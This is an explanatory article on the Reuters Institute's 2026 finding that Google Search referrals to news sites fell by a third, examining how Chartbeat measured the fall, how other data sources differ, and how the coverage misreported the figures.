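# The one-third fall in search traffic to news sites reported by the Reuters Institute in January 2026

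## What the report says and the terms it uses

In January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, a yearly outlook for the news industry by the researcher Nic Newman. It reports that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. It also reports that news executives expected their traffic from search engines to fall by a further 43%, on average, over the following three years.

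Chartbeat, an analytics company whose code on client news sites records page views and where they came from, measured the 33% fall by counting visits from Google in one month and again twelve months later. The 43% fall is what news executives expect. Newman asked them how they thought traffic from search engines in general, not just Google, would have changed in three years' time, and averaged their answers. Much of the coverage did not distinguish between the two figures, although Newman did when presenting them in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, remarking "so that's about expectation" before turning to what Chartbeat had recorded.

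### Why search matters to a news site

A referral is a page view that begins when a reader follows a link from another site or app. Going straight to the news site or its app, or clicking from one page of the site to another, does not count. If someone hears about a rail strike, types "train strike Friday" into Google and taps a newspaper's link in the results, the newspaper gets one referral. The newspaper paid Google nothing for it, and the reader may not have had any particular newspaper in mind.

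Such visits bring in money through advertising and subscriptions. Ads earn money directly when people open a page. Subscriptions take longer, since a new reader from Google sees an article or two before being asked to pay, and only occasionally does. Google tells site owners in its guide to its AI search features that the people it sends may "convert by becoming a subscriber". Among the commercial publishers in Newman's survey, 76% named subscriptions and memberships as an important source of revenue for the year ahead, and 68% named display advertising. In the podcast, Newman described the fear that people will get their answer on Google's own page and never click through to the publisher's site, "which is where the monetisation happens".

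How much traffic a publisher loses depends on how much of its audience comes from search. Losing a third of search traffic reduces a site's total page views by about 3% if search supplies a tenth of them, and by about 17% if it supplies half. Similarly, in the Reuters Institute survey, upmarket subscription publishers with many direct visitors are fairly hopeful about their own business, while those that depend on advertising and print are much less hopeful.

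For the same reason, a one-third fall in search traffic does not mean that news sites lost a third of their readers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across all publishers Chartbeat measures worldwide fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025. Axios called that drop normal and attributed it to factors other than search, such as a year without major elections. Direct visits and clicks within sites partly offset news publishers' losses from search.

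### Google's products and the words for them

"Google Search traffic" here means referrals from Google's unpaid ("organic") results. The Reuters Institute's charts exclude Google News from this category and show Google Discover separately.

Discover is a feed of articles that Google alone chooses and shows to people who have not searched for anything. Google (2019) described it as a way to keep up with favourite topics "without needing a query", and said it appears in the Google app, on the Google home page on phones, and after a swipe to the right on Google's Pixel phones. Google has since added posts from X and Instagram and short YouTube videos to the feed (*Catch up with the creators and publishers you care about on Discover*), so news articles now compete with more kinds of content. Google classes Discover as a feature within Search, so a publisher who complains about "Google traffic"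 may mean search, Discover or both. Chartbeat's count of Discover referrals fell by 21% over the year in which search referrals fell by 33%.

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above the links on some results pages. Google's ordinary ranking systems first retrieve relevant pages from its index. A language model then writes an answer based on those pages and links to some of them. The model may also run several related searches. In Google's example, when a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system also looks up the best herbicides and how to keep weeds from coming back. A summary can therefore draw on a news article and leave the reader with no need to open it. However, most searches produce no overview. Google writes in *AI features and your website* that overviews "often don't trigger", and Newman put their share at about 10% of results in the United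 States.

AI Mode is a separate, conversational search that answers in full text, with links as citations. Google recommends it for questions that might once have taken several searches. By the time Newman wrote, people in 120 markets could use it. When Google introduced it, the trade body News Media Alliance warned that it would deprive publishers of "both traffic and revenue", the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

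Search Console, the tool in which Google shows site owners how their sites perform in Google Search, counts clicks on links inside AI Overviews and AI Mode answers as search traffic. It does not separately count readers lost to AI answers, so site owners see only a smaller total, which can have several causes.

A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening a website. Newman cites a number of studies in which such searches were markedly more common when an AI Overview was present. But the term applies whatever the user's reason for not clicking. It includes a person who reads a football score at the top of the results page and a person who gives up and closes the browser. A zero-click search also doesn't always mean a lost visit for a news site, since the person might otherwise have clicked on a shop or an encyclopedia.

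The last term, core update, refers to a broad change in how Google ranks pages and is unrelated to AI summaries. Google announces several of these updates a year. It compares them to revising a list of your twenty favourite restaurants, where a restaurant can move down because new places have opened or you have reconsidered old ones, without having got worse. The effect on a site can still be drastic. Google's example of a large drop is a page that moves from fourth place to twenty-ninth, where few people will scroll. Google also makes smaller changes that it does not announce, so a list of official updates would not include every ranking change that might have affected a publisher's traffic.

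### What kind of document it is

Newman is a senior research associate at the Reuters Institute and also consults for news companies on digital strategy. The report comes out every January, and the 2026 edition appeared on the 12th. It is based mainly on a survey of 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries and territories. Newman calls them a "strategic sample", meaning that he chose people for the positions they hold rather than at random. Search Engine Journal's *Survey*, a news item for people who work in search marketing, was unusual in warning readers that the group does not represent the whole industry.

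Newman supplements the survey with commentary and outside data, including the Chartbeat counts. The report is wide-ranging and at times playful, with nine themed chapters, a glossary of phrases to listen out for in the coming year (such as "vibe coding") and forecasts, including one that a sitting national leader may soon start a podcast. Search traffic takes up part of one chapter. The Reuters Institute's abstract for *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026* aptly calls it a "predictions report". It is good evidence of what people who run news organisations think, but Newman did not design it to find out why traffic fell. That would require at least comparing searches that produced an AI Overview with similar searches that did not.

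News leaders were worried about losing search traffic before the Chartbeat figure was published. Newman and Federica Cherubini surveyed 326 of them for the Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions 2025*, and 74% were concerned that AI summaries would reduce their search traffic.

Google helps fund the report, which is part of the institute's Digital News Project. The project's sponsor is the Google News Initiative, the company's programme of support for journalism, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Project* page. A one-year extension of the grant, to August 2026, was worth $2.07 million, according to the institute's *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*. That sum also pays for the Digital News Report, a much larger annual study of how people get their news. Google has since renewed the grant for another year. The Thomson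 Reuters Foundation is the institute's core funder, and the institute states that no other funder has a role in its governance.

### The caution that the headlines left out

Newman did not attribute the 33% fall to AI, and wrote in the sentence giving the figure that "it is not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews". Newman noted that Google had largely kept overviews away from searches about hard news, perhaps because AI systems sometimes make things up, and that publishers of weather forecasts, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to have suffered. In the podcast, Newman added that it was very hard to separate the effect of AI Overviews and AI Mode from that of changes to Google's core algorithm. The starting month, November 2024, was also a high point, at least for American sites. A chart by Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, shows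 US visits to top news sites peaking that month, when the presidential election took place.

Google's sponsorship doesn't seem like a good reason to distrust a sentence that partly excuses Google. Newman published a number very unflattering to Google under the same sponsorship, and the point about ranking changes would hold no matter who paid for the report.

A stronger complaint is that the caution about causes is easy to miss. It appears in the second chapter, under a heading about "answer engines". The executive summary mentions the Chartbeat data without it, then moves straight to lifestyle publishers who say that AI Overviews have hurt them. The summary also says search traffic has "started to dip", a mild phrase for the loss of a third. Search Engine Journal's account follows the summary closely and repeats the word "dip". *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than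 40%*, the University of Oxford's announcement, says traffic "plummeted". Both leave out the caution.

Journalists also had an explanation ready before the new figures came out. Six months earlier, Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) had attributed falling traffic at news sites to AI summaries and chatbots. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, limited the headline to what Chartbeat had measured, but the article linked lifestyle sites' losses to AI summaries and omitted Newman's doubt about the total. TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) mentioned AI in the headline but acknowledged further down that its share of the decline was uncertain.

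Panda (2026), in *Google search traffic set to drop 40% as AI summaries squeeze publishers*, went furthest, writing that the report attributes the turning point to AI Overviews, which is close to the opposite of what Newman wrote. Panda also misreported the 33% fall in traffic as more than 33% of websites losing traffic. The size of the fall doesn't show how many sites lost traffic, because the loss could be spread across every site or concentrated in a few large ones.

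The expectation also changed as others repeated it. Panda's article presented it as a projection "according to data". PPC Land, a marketing news site, turned it into a loss of nearly half of publishers' remaining traffic from all sources, not just search. It also treated the survey as confirming that the decline would continue, which a survey cannot do. The executives answered in November and December 2025, after a year in which many had seen their own search traffic fall, and the 43% presumably partly reflects that experience.

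## How Chartbeat measured the one-third fall

Each time a browser loads or reloads a page on a client's site, Chartbeat's code sends the company a short message called a ping, and Chartbeat counts a page view. The count does not depend on Google or on anyone's recollection of the year.

### How a page view gets its source

When someone follows a link, the browser normally passes along the address of the page where the link was, called the referrer. Chartbeat's *Tips from the Chartcorps*, a guide for clients, lists two referrer fields among the contents of a ping, one for pages on other sites and one for pages on the client's own site. Chartbeat classifies the page view as search traffic if the first field holds Google's main address, and as internal traffic if the second field is filled.

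If a reader opens a newspaper's article about a court verdict from search results and then clicks through to two more articles on the same site, Chartbeat records three page views, one from search and two internal. PPC Land (2026) cautions that page views overstate the audience because one reader can generate many. This inflates a site's total much more than its search traffic, because only the first page of a visit is recorded as coming from Google.

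The one-third fall covers clicks on Top Stories, the block of news articles that Google inserts in the results for news-related searches, as well as clicks on the plain links around it. When Chartbeat's staff clicked on a Top Stories article, the ping showed the ordinary Google referrer, not Google News.

Many page views arrive with no referrer, and Chartbeat sorts these by the kind of page. According to its client glossary, Chartbeat counts a visit without a referrer to a homepage or section front as direct, because people type or bookmark such addresses. It puts a visit without a referrer to an article with a long address in a category named "Email, Apps, IMs", or dark social, because hardly anyone would type that address. Chartbeat's *What is dark social traffic?* explains that these readers probably followed a link from an app or page that does not pass on where they came from. Chartbeat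 is therefore guessing at the source of these visits, and a click from Google that loses its referrer will usually be counted as dark social.

### Telling Search from Discover

Discover is harder to count because its clicks look almost the same as clicks from search results. Google (2021) announced that Discover traffic from the Chrome browser would stop using its own referrer and use Google's main address instead, as Discover traffic from the Google app already did. Piano, a rival analytics company, no longer shows Discover as a separate traffic source. Its help page, *Why is Google Discover no longer visible as a separate traffic source?*, says Google no longer consistently sends the referrers that distinguished Discover from search.

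Chartbeat instead estimates the split, using the referrer, browser, operating system and other technical details to predict which visits Google would class as Discover. Bonnie Ray, who led the company's data science team, says in Chartbeat's *Google Discover now available in the Real-Time Dashboard* that the team was "initially convinced" that no reliable method existed. In the announcement, Chartbeat promises a close but never exact match with Google's Search Console figures and gives no error rate.

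The estimate dates from spring 2023. According to Chartbeat's *Introducing the Google Discover Referrer* (2023), the company started separating Discover from Google Search in March of that year and did not rework older data. It warned clients that their Google Search numbers would drop at that point because those numbers had included Discover visits. A chart note in Digiday's *Referral traffic from Google Discover increases in 2024* (2024) puts the change in May 2023. The Reuters Institute's longer comparison starts in that month, presumably because earlier data would mix the two products.

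An error in how Chartbeat separates Search from Discover is unlikely to explain the one-third fall. If Chartbeat had begun to count more search visits as Discover visits during 2025, Search would have appeared to fall and Discover to rise, but Discover fell too. Combined traffic from the two fell by about 26%, a figure that doesn't depend on how Chartbeat divides visits between them. It is calculated from the falls of 33% for Search and 21% for Discover, and from the Reuters Institute's comparisons of each with the much smaller traffic from ChatGPT, which imply that Discover was sending about 1.6 times as many visits as Search by late 2025.

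### Clicks that lose their referrer

The early version of AI Mode hid the source of its clicks. Stox (2025), in *Google Made It So You Can’t Track Clicks From AI Mode*, pasted the address of a web page that nobody was visiting into AI Mode and clicked the link in the answer. The analytics software recorded the visit as coming from an unknown source, because Google had marked the link with an instruction to the browser to withhold the referrer. Chartbeat would have classified such a click on an article as dark social.

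Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tracking Referrer Issue A Bug* (2025) reported that Google treated this as a mistake, and by May 31, 2025 Stox found the same clicks showing up as ordinary Google search traffic. The fault therefore began and ended between the two Novembers that Chartbeat compared. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Sidebar Links Don't Pass Referrers* (2026) described a related fault, in which links at the side of AI Mode answers still sent no referrer in early March 2026. Nobody seems to have established when this second fault began, so it may have removed some clicks from the November 2025 count.

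Chartbeat counts a click from AI Mode as Google Search traffic when the referrer is passed on. The 33% is therefore a net fall, because the search total already includes any such visits.

Chartbeat can also fail to count a visit as search traffic when a reader taps a search result and the phone opens the article in the publisher's own app, because the visit may arrive without a referrer. Chartbeat's *What is the Deep links push alerts referrer* says the company files such visits under links, together with taps on the app's own news alerts. Chartbeat can do this only for clients that have added its tracking software to their apps.

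These gaps make the count of search visits too low in any given month, but they don't necessarily distort the change over a year. If 5% of search clicks lost their referrer in both Novembers, the measured percentage fall would still be correct. Lost referrers would exaggerate the fall only if their share of clicks grew, and that share would have to grow enormously to account for a drop of one third.

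### The sites in the sample

The worldwide figures pool 2,576 sites, with 797 in the United States, 1,031 in Europe and 748 in the rest of the world. The Reuters Institute at first swapped the numbers of sites under its two charts and later added a correction, which did not change the percentages.

The report still describes the sample inconsistently. The executive summary refers to "hundreds of news sites", which fits only the American part of the sample. The chapter on search refers to "over 2,500 sites", and the correction refers to news websites that Chartbeat tracks.

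All the sites are Chartbeat clients. If the usual arrangement applied, they also agreed to share their data. Tobitt (2025) explains in *Publisher traffic sources* that an earlier set of 565 American and British sites had opted in to sharing anonymised data for research. The sample is not random, and organisations that pay for audience software are probably larger and more professional than the average news site.

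The 33% compares pooled totals, so a site with a million search visits affects it a thousand times as much as a site with a thousand. Losses also differed by region, and Europe lost only 17%. If the 748 sites outside the United States and Europe had done no worse than Europe, a 33% fall in the total would require American sites to have supplied about three-quarters of all the search traffic in November 2024. Either American sites supplied a very large share of the sample's traffic or sites outside both regions also lost a great deal.

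A more serious problem is that the sites may not have been the same throughout. Chartbeat's samples vary between publications, from the 565 sites just mentioned to about 3,750 in Digiday's article. If some publishers had cancelled their contracts during 2025, their visits would have been missing from the second count and would have looked like lost traffic. The Reuters Institute gives one number of sites for the whole period, which suggests a fixed list, but it does not say that every site was a client throughout.

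A shrinking sample seems unlikely to explain the one-third fall in search traffic. Departing clients take all their traffic with them, including visits from Facebook and X, yet the charts show that worldwide referrals from Facebook rose by 9% and those from X by 15% over the same twelve months.

### What the charts show

The Reuters Institute published two sets of changes, both ending in November 2025. One starts a year earlier and the other in May 2023.

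| Source of visits | Worldwide, one year | United States, one year | Worldwide, since May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | −33% | −38% | −21% |
| Google Discover | −21% | −29% | −18% |
| Facebook | +9% | +23% | −43% |
| X | +15% | +29% | −46% |

Europe differs on X as well as on search, as referrals from X fell 22% there over the year. The charts also have a row for all referrals, which Tobitt takes to mean all visits from outside the publisher's own site. On that reading, outside visits had fallen 24% worldwide since May 2023.

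Traffic from Google Search fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, but only 21% between May 2023 and November 2025. Both figures can be right only if traffic rose between May 2023 and November 2024. If May 2023 is set at 100, the 21% fall puts November 2025 at 79. That was 33% below November 2024, which therefore stood at 79 divided by 0.67, or about 118.

| Google Search traffic | One year | Since May 2023 | Implied level, Nov 2024 | Level, Nov 2025 |
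|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | −33% | −21% | 118 | 79 |
| United States | −38% | −22% | 126 | 78 |
| Europe | −17% | −17% | 100 | 83 |

*May 2023 = 100. The November 2024 levels are calculated from rounded percentages and could be off by a point or two.*

In the United States, search traffic was about 26% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. It then fell 48 points, from 126 to 78 on an index where May 2023 is 100, and more than half of that drop reversed the earlier rise. Worldwide, a little under half of the drop reversed an earlier rise. Europe had no earlier rise. By November 2025, the three regions' levels were within five points of each other.

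### Whether November 2024 was an unfair starting point

The likely cause of the bulge is the US presidential election on November 5, since visits to American news sites peaked that month. The bulge is also largest in the United States and absent in Europe.

But the burst of election reading was short. Chartbeat's *What we learned from a year’s worth of election data* (2024) reports that page views of election coverage peaked at 414 million the day after the vote and fell by 65% the next day, for a total of about 560 million over the two days. Chartbeat's whole network averaged around 33 billion page views a month in 2024, and search supplied roughly a tenth of them. Even if a quarter of the election page views had come from Google, they would have added only about 4% to the month's search traffic. This rough check leaves out the days before the vote and the weeks of political news that followed.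 Still, two days of heavy election reading can't explain why search traffic was 18% above its May 2023 level.

December is a better test because it had no election. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape*, an early 2026 report for clients, puts the fall in page views from Google Search at 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. If a spike in November 2024 had produced the one-third fall, the December fall should have been much smaller, but it was the same or slightly larger.

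The match is imperfect evidence. The December figure seems to cover Chartbeat's wider network, which also includes sites about health, gardening and other subjects, and Google began a core update on December 11, 2025 that may have lowered traffic that month. The figure is also worldwide, and an election effect could be larger in the United States alone, so the 38% fall there deserves more suspicion than the 33% fall worldwide.

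Europe's figures support the same conclusion as December's. European publishers covered the American election too, but their search traffic in November 2024 was no higher than in May 2023, so a high starting point cannot explain the 17% fall over the following year.

Search traffic may have been high throughout late 2024, not just in one week. The Reuters Institute's previous outlook, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* (2025), found no decline in search traffic across almost 2,000 sites and a 12% rise in Discover traffic over the year. Digiday's figures, also from Chartbeat, show that Google Search supplied 14.9% of visits in November 2024, up from 14% a year earlier. So publishers' search traffic fell from a fairly high level, which an election year may have helped raise.

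The comparison with May 2023 also has a flaw, because it sets a May against a November and people may search for more news in autumn than in spring. The one-year comparison avoids this by using the same month twice, so 33% is the better measure of how much search traffic changed during 2025. The 21% figure is a useful reminder that publishers had gained search visits not long before they lost them.

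Most of the fall seems to have come late, and Chartbeat says the decline was especially sharp from the middle of 2025. PPC Land instead describes a steady slide since January 2024, based on a Chartbeat graph that Axios published, in which Google Search fell from about 8.5% of page views to 5.8% by February 2026. A steady slide of that size would cut search traffic by about a fifth each year, which doesn't fit a 34% fall in the second year alone.

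### How much traffic the sites lost

After the fall, Google Search supplied 7.3% of the traffic in the Chartbeat data behind the Reuters Institute's charts. Before the fall, Google Search visits had equalled about 10.9% of current traffic (7.3 ÷ 0.67), so the lost visits equal about 3.6% of current traffic.

That calculation depends on whether the 7.3% is a share of all page views or only of visits from outside the site. Chartbeat has used both kinds of figure. In Tobitt's data for July 2025, the shares for direct, search, social, links and internal traffic add up to 100%, so they are shares of all page views. Digiday's shares for November 2024 are much higher for both search and direct traffic, so they probably leave out internal clicks.

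The 7.3% is almost certainly a share of all page views. Internal clicks make up about 41% of page views on news sites, so if 7.3% were a share of outside visits only, Google Search would have supplied 4.3% of all page views in November 2025. That share would then have had to grow by a third to reach the 5.8% that PPC Land read off the graph for February, and nothing suggests such a recovery.

The loss is that small because search had been bringing these sites only about a tenth of their page views. Traffic from Discover fell by a smaller percentage, but Discover had been the larger source, so publishers lost nearly as much from it, about 3.1% of current traffic by the same method.

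The direct loss somewhat understates the total, because a reader who never arrives from Google never clicks on a second article either. Internal clicks make up 41% of page views, so each arrival leads to about 0.7 further pages on average. If search readers clicked onward as often as other readers, the full loss would be about 6% of current traffic instead of 3.6%. They probably click onward less than readers who start at a homepage, so the true figure should be between the two.

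Chartbeat counted an average of 7.64 billion page views a week across its network in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, the 6% decline that Axios also reported. Attributing more than half of that decline to search would overstate search's share, because the 6% compares two full years, while the search figure compares two single months, the second near the end of the search decline. Averaged over 2025, the loss from search must have been smaller.

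Chartbeat's own numbers only weakly support its conclusion that traffic "isn't disappearing" but is being redistributed, with internal traffic and dark social "rising to fill the gap". Internal traffic on news sites rose from about 38% of page views in 2024 to about 41% since November 2025. Applied to the network's weekly totals, those shares give 2.90 billion internal page views (38% of 7.64 billion) and 2.95 billion (41% of 7.19 billion), an increase of less than 2%. The share rose mainly because other kinds of page views fell.

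Dark social grew from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 10% in January 2026. On the same weekly totals, it rose by about 40 million page views a week from 2024 to 2025, while total page views fell by 450 million. Chartbeat takes the growth as a sign of "genuine reader enthusiasm", with people sending articles to their friends. That may be right, but the category includes any article visit without a referrer, such as clicks from AI Mode links that don't pass one.

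Dark social's share of traffic rose by about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025, while the missing search visits equal 3.6% of traffic. Even if every extra dark social visit had really come from Google, most of the search loss would remain. This is only a rough limit on how many search visits Chartbeat could have misfiled, because dark social's share in November 2025 may have been above the year's average.

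Chartbeat sells tools for keeping readers on a site, and its report calls internal traffic "your most controllable growth lever" before inviting the reader to request a demonstration. This commercial interest doesn't make its counts less reliable, but it is a reason to give less weight to its optimistic interpretation of them.

### Small and large sites

The change in search traffic varied widely across the network, which the averages do not show. Chartbeat also grouped its clients by average daily page views and reported the change for each group.

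| Size of site | Daily page views | Change in search traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Large | more than 100,000 | −22% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |

Sources differ on the period these changes cover. Axios, which had the data from Chartbeat before others did, wrote in March 2026 that the changes took place "over the past two years", and Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) repeated this in July. Chartbeat's own report labels the same three numbers "YoY Change in Search", meaning year on year. Chartbeat's article on the findings, *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, lists them straight after the December-to-December figures and gives no period.

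Chartbeat's "search" category includes Discover, which it describes as one of the two major referrers within search. Traffic from Google Search fell by 34% from December to December, and traffic from Discover fell by 16% (Axios reports 15%). Weighted by the visits each one brings, the combined fall was 22% to 24% in one year. Large sites receive most of the traffic, so a 22% fall for them and much steeper falls for the rest would produce a total in that range.

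A two-year period fits the data less well. Discover traffic grew by 12% during 2024 in the Reuters Institute's sample, which offsets most of its later decline. The combined fall over two years is then roughly 17% to 20%, which is smaller than the fall for any of the three groups, and a total cannot fall by less than every one of its parts. Chartbeat's label is therefore more likely to be right. However, the estimate mixes several samples, and Axios may have had an explanation from the company that the published report leaves out, so the period remains uncertain until Chartbeat confirms it.

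If the category includes Discover, the 60% fall for small sites covers more than Google Search, so comparing it directly with the 33% fall would be a mistake.

Chartbeat attributes the spread to brand recognition, arguing that readers go straight to large publishers they know but rely on Google to find small ones. This explains well why a given loss of search visits would hurt small sites more, but not as clearly why they would lose a larger share of those visits. This may be because people who search for a famous newspaper by name still click its link whatever else is on the page, but Chartbeat did not separate these searches.

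Small sites may also differ in what they publish. The network includes recipe, health and hobby sites, and if these are more common among the small ones, part of the gap reflects subject rather than size. Chartbeat also does not say when it measured each site's size. If it sorted sites at the end of the period, a site that fell from 12,000 page views a day to 8,000 would count as small, and its loss would be included in the small group's total. A site that grew from 8,000 to 12,000 would no longer count as small, so its gain would be left out of that total. This would make small sites look worse than they were, and large sites better.

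## Why other traffic data gave different answers

In August 2025, five months before the Reuters Institute reported the one-third fall, the trade publication Press Gazette reported that search traffic was steady. Tobitt's report used Chartbeat data for 565 American and British news sites, which got 19.03% of their traffic from search in July 2025, after several months at about that level. That share was up from 15.52% in January 2019 and not far below the peak of 20.62% in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) called this the first study to support Google's claim that clicks had held steady since AI summaries arrived, but acknowledged that it contradicted what most people in the field were seeing.

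Both figures came from Chartbeat, and both are probably right. The August figure combined Google Search with Google Discover, measured a share of traffic instead of the number of visits, and used data only up to July. The two figures also covered different groups of sites, but this explains the least of the gap between them.

### Discover inside the search figure

Tobitt noted that the search figure included Discover, which by then sent publishers more readers than Google's results pages did. A week earlier, Buttle (2025), in *Why publishers should worry about growing reliance on Google Discover*, had published Chartbeat's split between Discover and search for a larger group of almost 2,000 sites worldwide. Google supplied 25% of their traffic, 17% from Discover and 8% from search. If the 565 American and British sites had the same mix, their 19% was roughly 13% Discover and 6% search.

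A figure that combines search and Discover traffic can stay level while search traffic falls sharply. A site that gets 10% of its page views from search and 9% from Discover has a combined "search" share of 19%. If search then drops to 6% and Discover rises to 13%, the combined share is still 19%.

Tobitt's article says that Google, "not including Discover", made up 96.2% of search traffic, which is impossible if most of that traffic was Discover. The figure probably does include Discover, because it had barely changed since 2019 and would have dropped sharply in 2023 if Chartbeat had removed Discover when it began to separate it from search results. Chartbeat could instead have counted Discover under external links, whose share of traffic more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, but then Google's results pages alone would have supplied about 18% of these sites' page views, more than twice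 the 8% in Buttle's larger group.

### Search fell first, Discover later

Chartbeat's figures from different dates give a rough picture of what happened between the two Novembers.

| Share of page views, worldwide | November 2024 | Summer 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Google Discover | 14% | 17% | 12% |
| Both together | 24% | 25% | 19% |

*The summer figures are Buttle's. Those for November 2025 use Google Search's 7.3% share in the Reuters Institute's data and the estimate that Discover sent about 1.6 times as many visits. Those for November 2024 work backwards from the falls of 33% and 21%, assuming that total page views fell by 6%.*

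By the summer, Search was sending news sites less traffic than in November 2024 and Discover was sending more, so the total had hardly changed. Traffic from Discover then fell steeply, and the total fell with it. Press Gazette's July figure came from near the end of the period when Discover's growth offset the losses from Search.

The columns cover different groups of sites, so a gap of one or two points means little. But in another set of Chartbeat figures, the combined total drops sharply at the same time. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) lists search's share for each quarter, presumably including Discover, as in Chartbeat's other reports. North American publishers got 21%, 20% and 21% of their page views from search in the first three quarters of 2025, then 16% in the fourth and 13% in the first quarter of 2026. In Northern Europe,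 the share fell from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 to 15% in the first quarter of 2026.

Chartbeat's combined total fell sharply from the middle of 2025. That timing fits Discover well, but Search alone had probably lost a good deal of traffic well before then. PPC Land reported that, in Chartbeat data from July 2023 to April 2025, traditional Google Search fell from about 16% of referrals to 10%, with the turning point in late October 2024. These shares look too high to include clicks within a site, so they aren't exactly comparable with those in the table.

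The choice of sites explains little of the contradiction. Search referrals fell by 38% in the United States, more than the worldwide figure, so a group of American and British sites should have made the decline easier to see. Search Engine Roundtable suspected that most of the 565 sites were fairly large publishers, and large sites lost a smaller share of their search traffic than small ones. But large sites also account for most of the pooled total behind the one-third fall.

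### A steady share of a shrinking total

Suppose a news site gets 1,000,000 page views in July, 190,000 of them from search. A year later it gets 800,000, with 152,000 from search. Search supplies 19% of the total both times, yet the site has lost 38,000 page views from search, a fifth of its search traffic. The share stays level because the site lost other traffic at the same rate.

Something similar happened to the biggest American news sites. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, found that combined monthly visits to the top 50 fell 37%, from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026. Visits from unpaid search results fell 42%, but search's average share of the sites' traffic fell only from 32% to 30%, so someone looking at the shares alone would have missed the decline.

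The share was also 32% in July 2025, the month of Press Gazette's Chartbeat figure. Only six of the top 50 American news sites had more visits that month than a year earlier, according to Search Engine Land's *News site traffic is shrinking* (2025). CNN's visits fell 38% and Fox News's fell 26%.

This effect was probably much smaller in Chartbeat's data. Total page views fell only 6%, so a steady share would have hidden a loss of about 6% in search traffic. Tobitt mentioned in the August 2025 article that volume was up slightly, although it isn't clear whether that meant all search traffic or only Google's. Counting Search and Discover together hid a much larger loss.

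### NewzDash's shares of Google traffic

In December 2025 NewzDash, which tracks how news publishers perform on Google, released figures that looked far worse than Chartbeat's. Its chief executive, John Shehata, had analysed more than 400 news publishers worldwide, and PPC Land published the figures.

| Share of publishers' Google traffic on mobile | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
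| Web search | 51.10% | 32.21% | 28.23% | 27.42% |
| Discover | 37.03% | 60.36% | 65.50% | 67.51% |

The 51% and the 27% are shares of the traffic that Google sends, not percentage declines. In both 2023 and late 2025, the figures for web search and Discover, plus small amounts from Google News and the News, Image and Video tabs, add up to 100%, which percentage declines would not be expected to do.

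Some of the coverage treated the shares as declines anyway. MediaPost's *Google Search Traffic Shifts To Discover Mobile* reported the first two search shares as yearly losses of 51% in 2023 and 32.21% in 2024. If that had happened, publishers would have ended 2024 with about a third of the search traffic they had in 2022. The article later included Shehata's warning that the numbers were shares, not click volumes. PPC Land explained the distinction correctly but wrote in its headline that publishers had lost half their Google search traffic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025) described the change as 25 percentage points "less traffic", which also makes a change in the traffic mix sound like a drop in visits.

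The same change in shares could result from very different changes in visits. If Google had sent the same total number of visits in both periods, search visits would have fallen by 46%. But the shares would also have changed this way if search visits had stayed level and Discover visits had more than tripled.

Chartbeat's counts show that Discover traffic did not triple, at least on the sites it measures, but they also conflict with NewzDash's figures. Chartbeat has recorded falls of 21% for Search and 18% for Discover since May 2023, so the ratio between the two would hardly have changed. NewzDash's publishers went from about 0.7 Discover visits for each search visit in 2023 to about 2.5 in late 2025.

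NewzDash may have the better split between Search and Discover traffic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sending More Discover Traffic But Less Search Traffic To Publishers* (2024) reported that an earlier NewzDash analysis used 8.1 billion clicks from Search Console, where Google itself separates the two. If Shehata used Search Console again, the split doesn't depend on guesswork, whereas Chartbeat's method of telling Discover from Search was only about two months old in May 2023. The difference could also come from the choice of publishers. Chartbeat is the better source for the number of visits lost, which can't be calculated from shares alone.

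### Similarweb's estimates of visits

Similarweb is an analytics company that estimates how many visits websites receive, including sites that have never shared their own numbers with it. Its models use browsing data from a panel of people who use its consumer products. Similarweb says the models also use analytics from millions of websites and apps, some of which it gets through partners.

Chartbeat's code counts every page that loads on a client's site, while Similarweb has to scale up from a panel that covers only a sample of people. The result will be wrong if the panel differs from the public, for instance by including too few people who read the news on their phones. Similarweb says it expects its estimates to show the same trends as a site's own measurements, but not to match them exactly. That seems reasonable for big sites, which many panel members visit, though a change in the panel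 could still look like a change in traffic.

Similarweb also counts visits instead of page views, so clicks within a site don't add to its totals. This largely explains why search supplied about 32% of traffic to leading American sites in Similarweb's data for July 2025 but only 19% in Chartbeat's. Clicks within a site made up 39% of Chartbeat's page views, and excluding them raises search's share from 19% to 31%. The two sources' figures may then be so close partly by chance, because Similarweb may not count Discover as search.

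Similarweb's estimates of search visits were already falling when Press Gazette called search traffic steady. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2025) reported that visits to news publishers from unpaid search results in the United States fell by more than a fifth, from a peak of over 2.3 billion in July 2024 to 1.8 billion in June 2025. Press Gazette reported a drop from the same peak to under 1.7 billion.

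Tobitt's longer comparison, published in August 2026, gives the changes in the biggest sites' traffic over two years and over the most recent year. The change in the earlier year can be calculated from these figures, which suggests when the sites lost their traffic.

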